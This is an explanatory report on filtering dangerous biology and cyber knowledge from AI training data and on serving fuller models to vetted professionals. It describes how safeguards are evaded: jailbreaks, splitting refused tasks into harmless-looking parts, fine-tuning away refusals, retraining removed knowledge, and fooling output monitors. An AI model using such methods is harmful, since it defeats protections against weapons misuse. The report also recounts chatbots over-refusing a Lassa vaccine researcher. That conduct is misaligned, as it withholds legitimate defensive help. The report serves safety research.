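# Unfiltered AI models for vetted biosecurity and cybersecurity professionals

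## Background: filtering dangerous knowledge and what defenders lose

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and summarize research. Some of what they learn is dual-use knowledge, which can serve both protection and attack, such as how a virus evades immunity or how an intruder exploits a software flaw. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers can also go further and remove text on dangerous subjects from the training data, so that the model never learns it. People who design vaccines, treat patients or defend computer networks then lose a useful tool. One proposed remedy is to offer a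 filtered model to everybody and a fuller version to people whose identity and work the developer has checked.

### How a model comes to know things

A model gains most of its knowledge during a stage of training called pretraining. A training program takes passages from a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and has the model predict each next word. After a wrong guess, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the right word becomes slightly more likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Because developers don't enter facts by hand, they can't easily find and delete a particular one, such as a fact about influenza. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that it is also hard to remove a single capability precisely from a finished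 model. Pretraining a leading model from scratch takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is the main obstacle to pretraining every model twice.

Pretraining produces a "base model", which continues a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of material, such as sample answers or records of which replies people preferred. At this stage the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that post-training brings them out in a usable form. This division is less clear for reasoning skills, where post-training accounts for a growing share of recent progress, but it mostly holds for factual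 knowledge of pathogens or malware. A model that refuses to discuss a virus has therefore usually been trained on plenty of text about it.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it, but many companies keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service. Requests go to the company's machines from a chat page or through an API (a channel for requests from other software), and only the output comes back. The company can inspect the traffic, block an answer, close an account or quickly replace the model.

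Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. This greatly helps researchers and small companies, who can run the model on their own computers, keep sensitive data in-house and adapt the model to a minority language or a medical specialty. But the developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or stop anyone from retraining them. A scheme in which a company checks its customers works only for hosted models, because no company controls who uses a downloaded one. Open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up by AI scientists from several countries.

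### Keeping knowledge out, or holding it back

Hazard filtering means removing text about a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how a team at the AI company Anthropic scored every document in the training set with a classifier, a small model trained to recognize harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team dropped the documents that scored above a threshold and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text, but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. For part of their work in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a method that takes less compute and starts with a keyword search. Documents with too many listed terms, such as "pathogen", go on to a classifier that evaluates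 their actual subject matter, and the rest stay in the training set.

Filtering is attractive because it is hard to extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. People get around a model's refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to avoid triggering them, but O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help an attacker if it lacks knowledge of the subject. Filtering is also one of the few precautions that stay in place after someone downloads the model's weights, though a determined person can train the missing knowledge back in.

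Filtering's main weakness is that it is crude. Even Rathi and Radford, who favor the method, call it "a blunt instrument". It happens before anyone uses the model, so it can't depend on who will ask or why. An ideal filter would remove exactly the text that makes a model better at causing harm. In practice, a classifier finds text about the dangerous subject, which is a larger and different set. It also misses some passages that build a dangerous skill without looking dangerous.

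A filtered model can still use hazardous text that a user pastes into the conversation or a search tool brings in, so O'Brien and colleagues want other defenses alongside filtering. A commenter replying to O'Brien raised a harder problem: a clever enough model might work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry, which nobody can filter out without wrecking the model. This concern grows as models get better at reasoning.

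The alternative is to let the model learn everything and control what it gives out. Developers usually do this with refusal training, which teaches the model during post-training to decline certain requests, and with separate classifiers that read requests and answers and block them or reroute them to another model. In this report, "safeguards" refers to both. They are much easier to adjust than training data, since a company can tighten or loosen a classifier in an afternoon, and can do so for individual customers.

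The main weakness of safeguards is that they leave the knowledge in the model's weights. On a hosted model, users can sometimes reach it with a jailbreak, or by splitting a forbidden task into steps that each look innocent. Safeguards are far weaker on an open-weight model, because a modest amount of fine-tuning removes the refusals, and the company's classifiers run on its own servers and are not included in the download. Researchers have also tried a compromise called unlearning, which attempts to erase a subject from a model after pretraining. So far it has tended to hide the knowledge more than remove it, and a little further training often brings it back.

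Safeguards have a second problem. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) observes that whether a request is harmful often depends on who makes it and why, which a system can't reliably determine from the text alone. Anyone can claim to be a virologist, so the system will sometimes refuse real virologists and sometimes help impostors. Wybitul calls these errors over-refusals and under-refusals. Hardening the system against jailbreaks won't fix them, because the missing information lies outside the conversation.

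### The lost-knowledge objection

In Wybitul's example of what defenders stand to lose, a vaccine researcher asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Antibodies are the molecules the immune system uses to latch on to these proteins. The researcher needs the answer because many vaccines work by exposing the immune system to those features before the virus arrives. Someone who wanted a virus to evade the immune system would need the same answer to know what to change.

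The same problem arises in cybersecurity. Suppose an analyst finds an unfamiliar program on a hospital server and suspects it is malware. To write a rule that will catch it on other machines, she has to understand how such programs start themselves up, hide from antivirus software and contact whoever controls them. A text that explains this well would help both her and someone writing new malware.

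The lost-knowledge objection is that hazard filtering removes knowledge that defenders, clinicians and researchers need. A weak form of the objection is that filters are imprecise and remove harmless documents too. O'Brien and colleagues concede this about their own filters, which they designed to err toward removing too much. They regard accuracy as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve, and they may well be right.

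The strong form of the argument holds even if the classifier is perfect. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) states the premise that the facts that make vaccine development possible also lower the barrier to a biological threat, and that the dangerous and benign parts of the field share their vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. If so, attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge, and even a perfect filter removes the answer to the vaccine researcher's question. Everyone who uses that model loses the answer, whatever their credentials, and no later change of settings can restore it. Attackers may have other sources, including models whose developers filtered nothing, while a public-health laboratory that has to use approved software may not. On this view, filtering could leave defenders worse off relative to attackers, even if attackers also lose something.

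Lee and colleagues describe a less obvious drawback of filtering. They argue that a model needs exposure to hazardous material to refuse precisely, because a model that cannot tell a dangerous question from a similar harmless one is likely to refuse both. This part of the case is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the argument holds for tendencies, such as producing abusive language, but not for precise technical facts, where a model's ignorance may be enough protection.

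How much weight the strong form deserves depends on how much the two kinds of knowledge overlap, which surely varies. A production recipe for a weapon has few protective uses, while the biology of immune evasion has many. Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question how far a filter can remove only the harmful knowledge. Defenders can partly work around the loss by giving a filtered model the documents it lacks. A virologist could supply the relevant papers, for example, but she would already need to know which ones those are, and a model without the background would probably explain them poorly.

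AI safeguards already obstruct some defensive work. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes answering a call from Nigeria's government for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged there. The researcher asked three chatbots how the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in Nigeria should guide the choice of viral sequences. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese system, helped through to the design of the vaccine's epitopes, the small pieces of a virus that the immune system recognizes. This is one person's account, and the researcher supports biological safeguards in general. But it shows a defender getting help from a less cautious chatbot after two others held back, which raises doubts about how much their caution achieved.

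According to the researcher, safeguards caused the trouble in that case, not filtering. A company whose model has the knowledge could have lifted the restriction for a verified vaccine laboratory. If the company had filtered virology out of the training data, lifting the restriction would not have helped, because the model would have lacked the knowledge.

### Two versions, and two kinds of restricted model

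A developer can offer one model to the public and a second, less restricted model only to users who have passed a check of their identity, employer or purpose. A scheme for checking users and granting them access is called a trusted access program. Rathi and Radford suggest this arrangement for companies that keep their weights private, with a filtered model for the general public and a fully capable one for trusted users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call separate models for different users the "gold standard". They connect it to least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each person only the permissions their task requires. They also think that the obvious way to do this, pretraining each version separately, is too expensive.

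The phrase "restricted model" can refer to two kinds of model. An **unfiltered model** has knowledge in its weights that the public model lacks, either because it didn't go through the hazard filtering applied to the public model or because the developer later taught it the missing material. A **permissive model** has much the same knowledge as the public one, but the developer has trained or configured it to refuse and block less. The cybersecurity programs that AI companies now run use permissive models.

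A permissive model and an unfiltered one may look alike to a vetted user, since both answer questions that the public version does not. But if the restricted model is merely permissive, the public model contains nearly everything it does, and a stranger with a good enough jailbreak can get that knowledge without being vetted. The same jailbreak yields much less when the restricted model is unfiltered, because the sensitive knowledge is in a different set of weights. The developer could then even consider releasing the filtered model for download, which would be reckless if refusals were the only safeguard.

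They also address different problems. A permissive model deals with over-refusal, which was the Lassa researcher's problem. Only an unfiltered model can meet the lost-knowledge objection, and it will usually need looser safeguards as well, or it will refuse questions that a filtered model couldn't answer well. Loosening the safeguards on a filtered model doesn't help the vaccine researcher who asks about surface proteins, because the model still lacks the knowledge to give a good answer.

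## The proposal to serve different models to different users

### From vetting users to building a second model

When OpenAI launched GPT-3, an early large language model, it kept the weights private and let approved users access the model over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this as an early case of a general approach, in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them the model itself. Shevlane argued that a developer can separate beneficial from harmful access to a hosted service by offering different tiers to different kinds of user, whereas know-how about a dual-use technology can't be divided so neatly.

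In one of Shevlane's examples, a developer doesn't want its model to diagnose patients. It could strip medical text from the training data, or it could leave the text in, vet its users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool. Vetting is a substitute for filtering in this example, but later proposals combine the two.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a January 2024 post by AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, contains an early plan of this kind. They assumed that jailbreaks would keep working and looked for other ways to prevent a catastrophe. They considered a small group of non-experts who want to build a biological weapon and would probably need hundreds of answers from a model to do it. Under the plan, an AI company would remove biology text, especially virology and synthetic biology, from its training data and check that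 the model was weak in the subject. If some customers needed biology, the company would fine-tune its base model on the removed text and offer that version as a separate service.

Most of the plan concerns the precautions around that second model. Customers would have to submit a passport or similar identification and pay perhaps five times the usual price, which would discourage casual use and help fund the monitoring. Several AI monitors would score each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught misusing the model and report them to the FBI.

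The monitors in this plan don't have to be very good. Suppose an attack takes 100 questions and the monitors have only a 5% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. But an attacker who finds a phrasing that fools all the monitors once can probably fool them again, which would make the true figure lower. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that the plan fails against someone who can do this consistently. They hope that bans will leave attackers too few attempts to learn how. The passport check matters because it makes a second account hard to get.

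They did not think a separate model was an option for cybersecurity, because the main model would probably be capable of cybercrime whatever the company did. They don't explain why, but hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no company wants to remove. They proposed monitoring the main model instead. That judgment has held up so far, since the companies that now run cybersecurity programs use permissive models.

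Two months later, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also proposed two versions, but from the opposite direction, by removing hazardous knowledge from a finished model. The paper introduced a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and an unlearning method to lower a model's score on it. A developer would serve the unlearned model to everyday users and the original to approved ones, such as security professionals, virology researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The paper presented this as an answer to the worry that unlearning harms defenders.

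Their own results show that the worry was reasonable. After unlearning, the small model Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on the biology questions, down from 65.5% and close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its overall score on a broad test of general knowledge barely moved, but it did much worse on the parts covering introductory virology and computer security, subjects that defenders use every day.

Subtraction takes little extra compute, because the developer pretrains once and already has the fuller model, but unlearned knowledge is easier to restore than filtered knowledge. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with an unlearning method they credit to Li and colleagues, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times less text after unlearning than after their most effective kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford prefer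 addition, in which the developer pretrains a filtered model, then trains the missing material back in for trusted users. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also preferred addition, as does O'Brien in his branching recipe.

These proposals mostly address which users a developer can safely give access to. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI for cyber defense, criticizes developers for judging a capability by its potential for harm and rarely examining whether important defenders could use it safely. It recommends that developers actively seek out those defenders. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones and restrict the most dangerous to a select few, but defenders should gain the advantage in every case. In one of the report's schemes, a government or company keeps a very capable system to itself and uses it to test other organizations' networks,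 so that they benefit without having access to the model.

Some proposals would restrict far more than hazardous knowledge. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving students and the general public models of limited general ability, while researchers and businesses could get stronger ones, with stricter identity checks for higher tiers. This seems a serious disadvantage for people who only want help with ordinary work.

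### Wybitul's access controls

None of this settles which questions should require a credential. Wybitul proposes a procedure for deciding.

The developer and outside experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into content categories by subject and risk. A label like "dangerous pathogens" is too broad, so the experts would break the work into components, such as obtaining, growing and purifying a pathogen, and judge how often each one is used for harmless or harmful purposes. Wybitul argues that such a breakdown is at least sometimes possible, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

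Each category then gets a verification requirement. In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification.

The system classifies the model's answer as it is being generated and checks whether the user has the credential required for that category. If the user lacks it and the classification is clear, the system refuses and names the missing credential. If the classification is uncertain, the system might instead let the model finish, keep a fuller log and run another safety review before the user sees anything.

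Suppose someone with no credentials asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The model begins to answer, the classifier puts the answer in the high-risk category, and the system finds no biosafety certification on the account. It withholds the answer and explains how to get access. A vaccine researcher who has already registered her certification asks the same question and gets a full reply. Access depends on the registered certification, so an unregistered user who claims in the conversation to be a virologist is refused even if the claim is true.

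Wybitul argues that serving different models to different users can only help with over-refusals, provided the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused. Users can accept the refusal, as they do now, or get verified. This seems right as long as the developer doesn't start refusing more requests, which it might feel freer to do once verification is available. Reducing under-refusals has a more obvious drawback, because people would need credentials for answers they can now get without any, though Wybitul estimates that this would add little friction in pathogen biology.

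Wybitul left the categories themselves to future experts. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, have since drawn up a set for biology, along with 542 test questions written by 15 specialists:

| Set | What it covers | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow group of topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody by default; biosecurity evaluators after further vetting |
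| Biomedical dual-use research | Methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and general or widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers exclude the narrowest set from the training data entirely, so even a verified scientist's model would have a gap, although a much smaller one than a broad virology filter leaves. They also seem to draw the lines between tiers differently from Wybitul. A general question about what antibodies recognize on a virus might well count as Related Biology, which is open to everyone, whereas Wybitul puts viral surface proteins in the highest tier, a difference that would affect vaccine researchers.

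### Separate models, expert modules or output classifiers

Wybitul considers three ways to build such a system. The simplest is to train separate models with different knowledge and send each user to the one that matches their credentials. This is robust because the forbidden knowledge is "physically absent" from the model an unverified user uses. But Wybitul calls it impractical, since a developer might have to train and maintain dozens of versions.

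The number of models needed depends on how finely the developer divides the credentials. If users can qualify separately for each of five categories, there are 32 (2⁵) possible combinations. If each credential also covers everything below it, the developer needs only one model per tier. Wybitul's objection is therefore a good one against fine-grained credentials, but much weaker against the proposal for just two versions, one public and one restricted. Adding the filtered material back later is meant to avoid a separate problem, the cost of a second pretraining run.

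A developer could also build a single model with a small added component, called an expert module, for each restricted subject. The developer would first make a model unlearn those subjects, then train a new model to imitate it, while directing what the new model learns from virology text, for example, into the virology module alone. When a user asks about virology, that module switches on. A monitor outside the model detects this, checks the user's credentials and stops the answer if they are missing. An attacker who found a way to keep the module switched off would avoid detection but would also lose the knowledge stored in it. The design was only theoretical in 2025, but Roland and colleagues have since trained modular models with up to 5 billion weights.

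The third option leaves the model unchanged and relies on an output classifier, which developers already use as a safeguard. The classifier has to run fast enough not to delay the reply, so it is sometimes less capable than the model it checks. Users can exploit this by getting the model to write in a form the classifier can't interpret.

The choice also determines whether the restricted model for vetted users is unfiltered, as with separate models, or permissive, as with output classifiers. Modules fall in between, since a developer could in principle run a public copy without the virology module.

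### Questions split into innocent parts

Wybitul's strongest claim for access controls is that they make "decomposition attacks" much harder. In such an attack, someone divides a task that the model would refuse into smaller questions that honest people also ask, and combines the answers elsewhere. A filter that checks one message at a time misses the attack because no single message is harmful. A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this, since blocking the smaller questions would also block the students and engineers who ask them for ordinary reasons.

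Under Wybitul's scheme, the system refuses sensitive questions by default, so an attacker needs real credentials and can't rely on clever wording. An attacker who splits a harmful question into parts still needs credentials if the parts fall into a restricted category, but not if they are basic biology or ordinary programming. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down entirely into concepts that harmless work also needs. The developer can widen the restricted categories, but then has to verify many more honest people.

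Identity checks also let a company consider requests from the same person together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a company doesn't know which requests came from the same person. They assembled 91 tasks that models refuse as a whole but whose parts look acceptable, and collected 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. They tested ten defenses, with a limit of blocking 1% of the honest requests. Every defense either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded that limit. On types of task new to the defenses, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

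Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defense also needs something such as a reliable way to link identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. A passport check can link identities and make new ones expensive, so their conclusion is good evidence for vetting, though not for any particular credential. Their analysis also shows that vetting has a limit, because the risk depends on who ends up with all the answers, and a group of properly verified people can pool theirs where the company can't see.

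In biology, there is another reason to check users as well as content. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content checks are poorly suited to AI protein design tools because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes three tiers of customer checks, based on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

A credential shows who somebody is but little about what they intend, and Wybitul acknowledges that both matter. A certified virologist with bad intentions would pass the credential check. Greenblatt and Shlegeris allowed for this by also monitoring customers after the passport check, and any version of the proposal probably has to do the same.

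Unlike an output classifier, a filtered public model still protects against an attacker who divides up the task, because it has few specialized answers to give. The attacker would have to rely on general knowledge or switch to another company's model, and switching is easy. When Marshall and colleagues put the 398 questions from their two restricted sets to 52 models, the most permissive one, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave substantive answers to 379 of them, or 95.2%. They didn't grade whether the answers were correct or useful in practice, so this figure is an upper limit on the help available. Still, a company that vets its customers carefully mainly restricts access to what its own model can do that the permissive ones can't. No law requires other companies to do the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists the lack of a binding verification regime for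 model access among the regulatory gaps.

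## Building two models by adding filtered data back

O'Brien has suggested that a company wanting two models with different knowledge could pretrain one model on the text they share, then split it in two. Pretraining each model from scratch would mean paying twice to train on the same grammar, history and algebra, since only a small part of the text would differ.

### The branching recipe

The recipe has four steps:

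1. The developer runs a hazard filter over its training data, puts the flagged documents aside and pretrains a model on the rest.
2. The same model goes through mid-training, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses more high-quality and specialized text. The developer filters this text too.
3. The developer copies the weights. One copy gets ordinary post-training and becomes the public model.
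4. The other copy gets continued pretraining on the flagged documents, along with any other sensitive material the developer wants it to learn. It then gets its own post-training and becomes the restricted model, which is open only to people who have registered in advance, such as biologists.

Continued pretraining works like pretraining and also needs a large body of text. Fine-tuning on a few thousand sample answers wouldn't be enough, because it can teach a model how to respond but not much virology. The developer makes the split before post-training because continued pretraining would probably weaken what post-training teaches, and the developer would have to repeat that work.

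O'Brien expects the public model to serve more than 99% of users and guesses that it might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The method suits subjects where only a small group of scientists needs the dangerous knowledge and the risk of misuse comes from the general public. That seems about right for growing pathogens, but the method suits computer security poorly because many programmers and system administrators need to know how attacks work.

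### How well filtering works

If the filter lets restricted data through, the public model will already contain knowledge that vetted users had to register to access. The approach therefore depends on how much of that knowledge a filtered model lacks.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter starts with a keyword list that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to go on to the classifier, so running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute for training the model. In their main experiments, they used the classifier only on the mid-training text of one model. Elsewhere they dropped every document that the keyword list caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

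They measured the result with the biology questions from Li and colleagues' WMDP test, after removing some that a model could answer by guessing. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice version. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but they did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

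The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, but the models still resisted. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps. One of these also failed when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, as a customer might with its own harmless text, while the filtered models showed no gain in hazardous knowledge.

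Filters that keep or drop whole documents are crude, because many documents touch on a subject only briefly. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical language. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but about half the text in those documents wasn't medical. They tried filtering individual tokens instead. A classifier marks each token that belongs to the subject. It uses the words on both sides, since "virus" can refer to influenza or to malware. The training program then either skips the marked tokens when it adjusts the weights, or replaces them with a blank so that they never reach the model.

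Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small show little sign of dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep the neighboring parts of biology. To measure how far a filter had set a model back, they calculated how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with blanked-out tokens, it was less than 1/7,000 of the compute they had used. For document filtering, it was about 1/30. These are the paper's "7,000-fold" and "30-fold" slowdowns, and both grew with model size. They measure how little a model knows after training, not how hard it would be to teach it the missing material.

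Token filtering drastically reduced the models' knowledge of medicine. When Rathi and Radford asked one token-filtered model how adults get botulism, it listed bullying, peer pressure and social media among the causes. Filtering also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not of more distant subjects.

A public model that invents medical answers would be a hazard of its own, so the model needs to learn to decline questions on the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to do this. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, without refusing more general questions. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtering result counts against Lee and colleagues' argument that a model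 needs exposure to hazardous material in order to refuse precisely. But small token-filtered models had trouble telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer might struggle to make such a model refuse questions on infectious disease while answering those on neurology.

These results may not hold for the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse at some size, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses.

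### Cheap for the developer, expensive for an attacker

The developer has to be able to restore the removed knowledge cheaply, but doing so should be expensive for anyone who obtains the public model's weights. Rathi and Radford expect retraining to be "reasonably efficient" for a developer but "still quite expensive for an adversary".

Their evidence for the developer's half is indirect. In an appendix, they trained models of up to 521 million weights and varied when filtering began. Starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A model evidently learns a good deal from seeing medical text for only part of its training, which is encouraging for a developer who plans to add some later. But the models in this experiment saw that text at the start of training, while the branching recipe adds it at the end. The result could even count against the recipe,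 because if early training matters most, a model may learn less from material added late.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a test. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers and measured how much text the models needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered models could match the unfiltered model, so adding knowledge back seems to work, at least by this measure. But predicting the next word of a paper is not the same as helping a clinician, and neither Rathi and Radford nor O'Brien and colleagues built the restricted branch and tried it on a specialist's work.

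Rathi and Radford ran that experiment to simulate an attack. A developer and an attacker would restore knowledge to the same model in the same way, so any difference in the effort required must come from the resources each has.

The developer still has the removed text, already sorted. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed about 47 billion tokens, assuming the flagged documents were of average length. Their simulated attack used less than 1/150 of that amount. A model could therefore resist the attack and still learn the subject properly from all the removed text.

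The attack needed little computing power, taking about 17 hours on two specialized chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is little retraining in absolute terms, and that anyone who could do it could continue for longer at little extra cost. They think good text is more likely to be the bottleneck. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, and assembling truly hazardous material would take more expertise. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues didn't publish the text they had removed.

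Keeping the text private gives only limited protection, because most pretraining text comes from public web pages and someone with enough computing power could collect the relevant part again with their own filter. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which a government or a well-funded company could manage but most amateurs could not.

A skilled attacker might also do more than feed papers to a model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by trial and error, with access to a web browser. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk.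 This is somewhat reassuring about gpt-oss, but the same effort applied to a stronger open-weight model might well produce a more capable one.

After more thorough filtering, both the developer and an attacker need more text to retrain the model. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, those trained with tokens blanked out needed about nine times as much medical text to catch up as those trained on document-filtered data. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, which helps both the developer and the attacker.

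This conflict matters mainly when the developer publishes the filtered model for download or somebody steals it. While the model stays on the developer's own servers, outsiders can't retrain it unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. A company that keeps the weights of both models private can therefore choose its filter mainly for how well it works and how cheaply the company can reverse it. A company that wants to release the public model's weights has a reason to spend more on a filter that is harder to reverse.

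### What two versions cost

If one pretraining run takes compute C, two separate runs take 2C, while branching takes C plus the compute for continued pretraining. The compute needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so continued pretraining adds about f × C, where f is the removed text as a share of all the training text.

The figures from O'Brien and colleagues give a rough value for f. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in a pretraining set of 500 billion tokens and 9.36% of those in a mid-training set of 50 billion. That is about 8.5% overall, so branching would require about 1.09C. The share of tokens removed is probably higher, because long documents are more likely to contain the listed terms. A developer would probably also mix in ordinary text to stop the model forgetting other subjects. If half the mixture were ordinary text,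 the extra training would double to 17% of C.

More precise filtering would lower the cost. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier to their keyword list, they removed 4.96% of mid-training documents instead of 9.36%.

Token filtering complicates this estimate because the words it removes are scattered through the training set, and a model learns little from them without the surrounding sentences. The developer would have to pick out whole documents and train on them again. In Rathi and Radford's data, 37% of documents were more than one-tenth medical, and training on all of those again would take over a third of C. The figure could be lower for a biosecurity model, because the developer could choose only the documents with the most filtered material, and medicine surely takes up far more of the web than the hazardous parts of virology do. Still, the method that best protects an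 open-weight public model may also make the restricted one more expensive.

Post-training may be the largest duplicated cost, since each branch needs its own. In the table, this cost is P, set to half of C for illustration.

| Arrangement | Pretraining | Post-training | Total if P = 0.5C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filtered model | C | P | 1.5C |
| Two separate runs | 2C | 2P | 3C |
| Branching, removed text only | 1.09C | 2P | 2.09C |
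| Branching, with equal ordinary text | 1.17C | 2P | 2.17C |

On these numbers, branching saves about 46% of the pretraining cost but only about 30% of the total. The restricted model adds 0.59C to the cost of offering the public model alone, and 0.5C of that is post-training. Branching therefore removes most of the cost that made a second model seem extravagant, but companies that spend heavily on post-training will save a smaller percentage.

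The developer also has to test both models for dangerous abilities and ordinary faults, and the restricted one presumably needs closer testing. It has to keep separate machines loaded with the restricted model's weights, even if fewer than 1% of its users ever need that model. Each time it pretrains a new public model, it has to add the filtered material back again. Each additional restricted subject can require another branch with its own post-training, which is why Roland and colleagues compared the cost of modular and separate models for five versions.

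O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option in a footnote: a company could keep only the filtered model and let it search a library of dual-use documents when a trusted user is asking. Their tests give this some support. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract. But the questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Planning a vaccine from forty papers with conflicting findings would still require continued pretraining. A library might be enough for a clinician who needs to look something up, and it would be sensible to try one before paying for a second model.

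### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The company also tested a version trained with that material included. Comparing the two offers a rare chance to see how such filtering affects a very large model. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

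Moonshot AI made the cut too late for it to count as full hazard filtering. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company increased post-training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

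Moonshot measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each model was given the source code, a short hint, the compiled program and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The original Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

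Without the cut, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The cut removed 9.5 of those points, or one-sixth. The rest of the gain presumably came from getting better at programming in general, which fits Greenblatt and Shlegeris's doubts about a separate model for cybersecurity. However, the 9.5-point drop doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter if the extra failures are on the flaws that are hardest to exploit. Filtering from the start of pretraining might have done more. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes ongoing research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence at all.

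The version that scored 90.5% is roughly what a trusted access program would offer to security professionals. Moonshot had already trained it, so releasing it as a restricted model would have required little extra training. Neither Maier nor Constantin mentions Moonshot offering it to vetted users or says whether the company has kept it. The launch post announces only K3.1 Pro and a faster variant.

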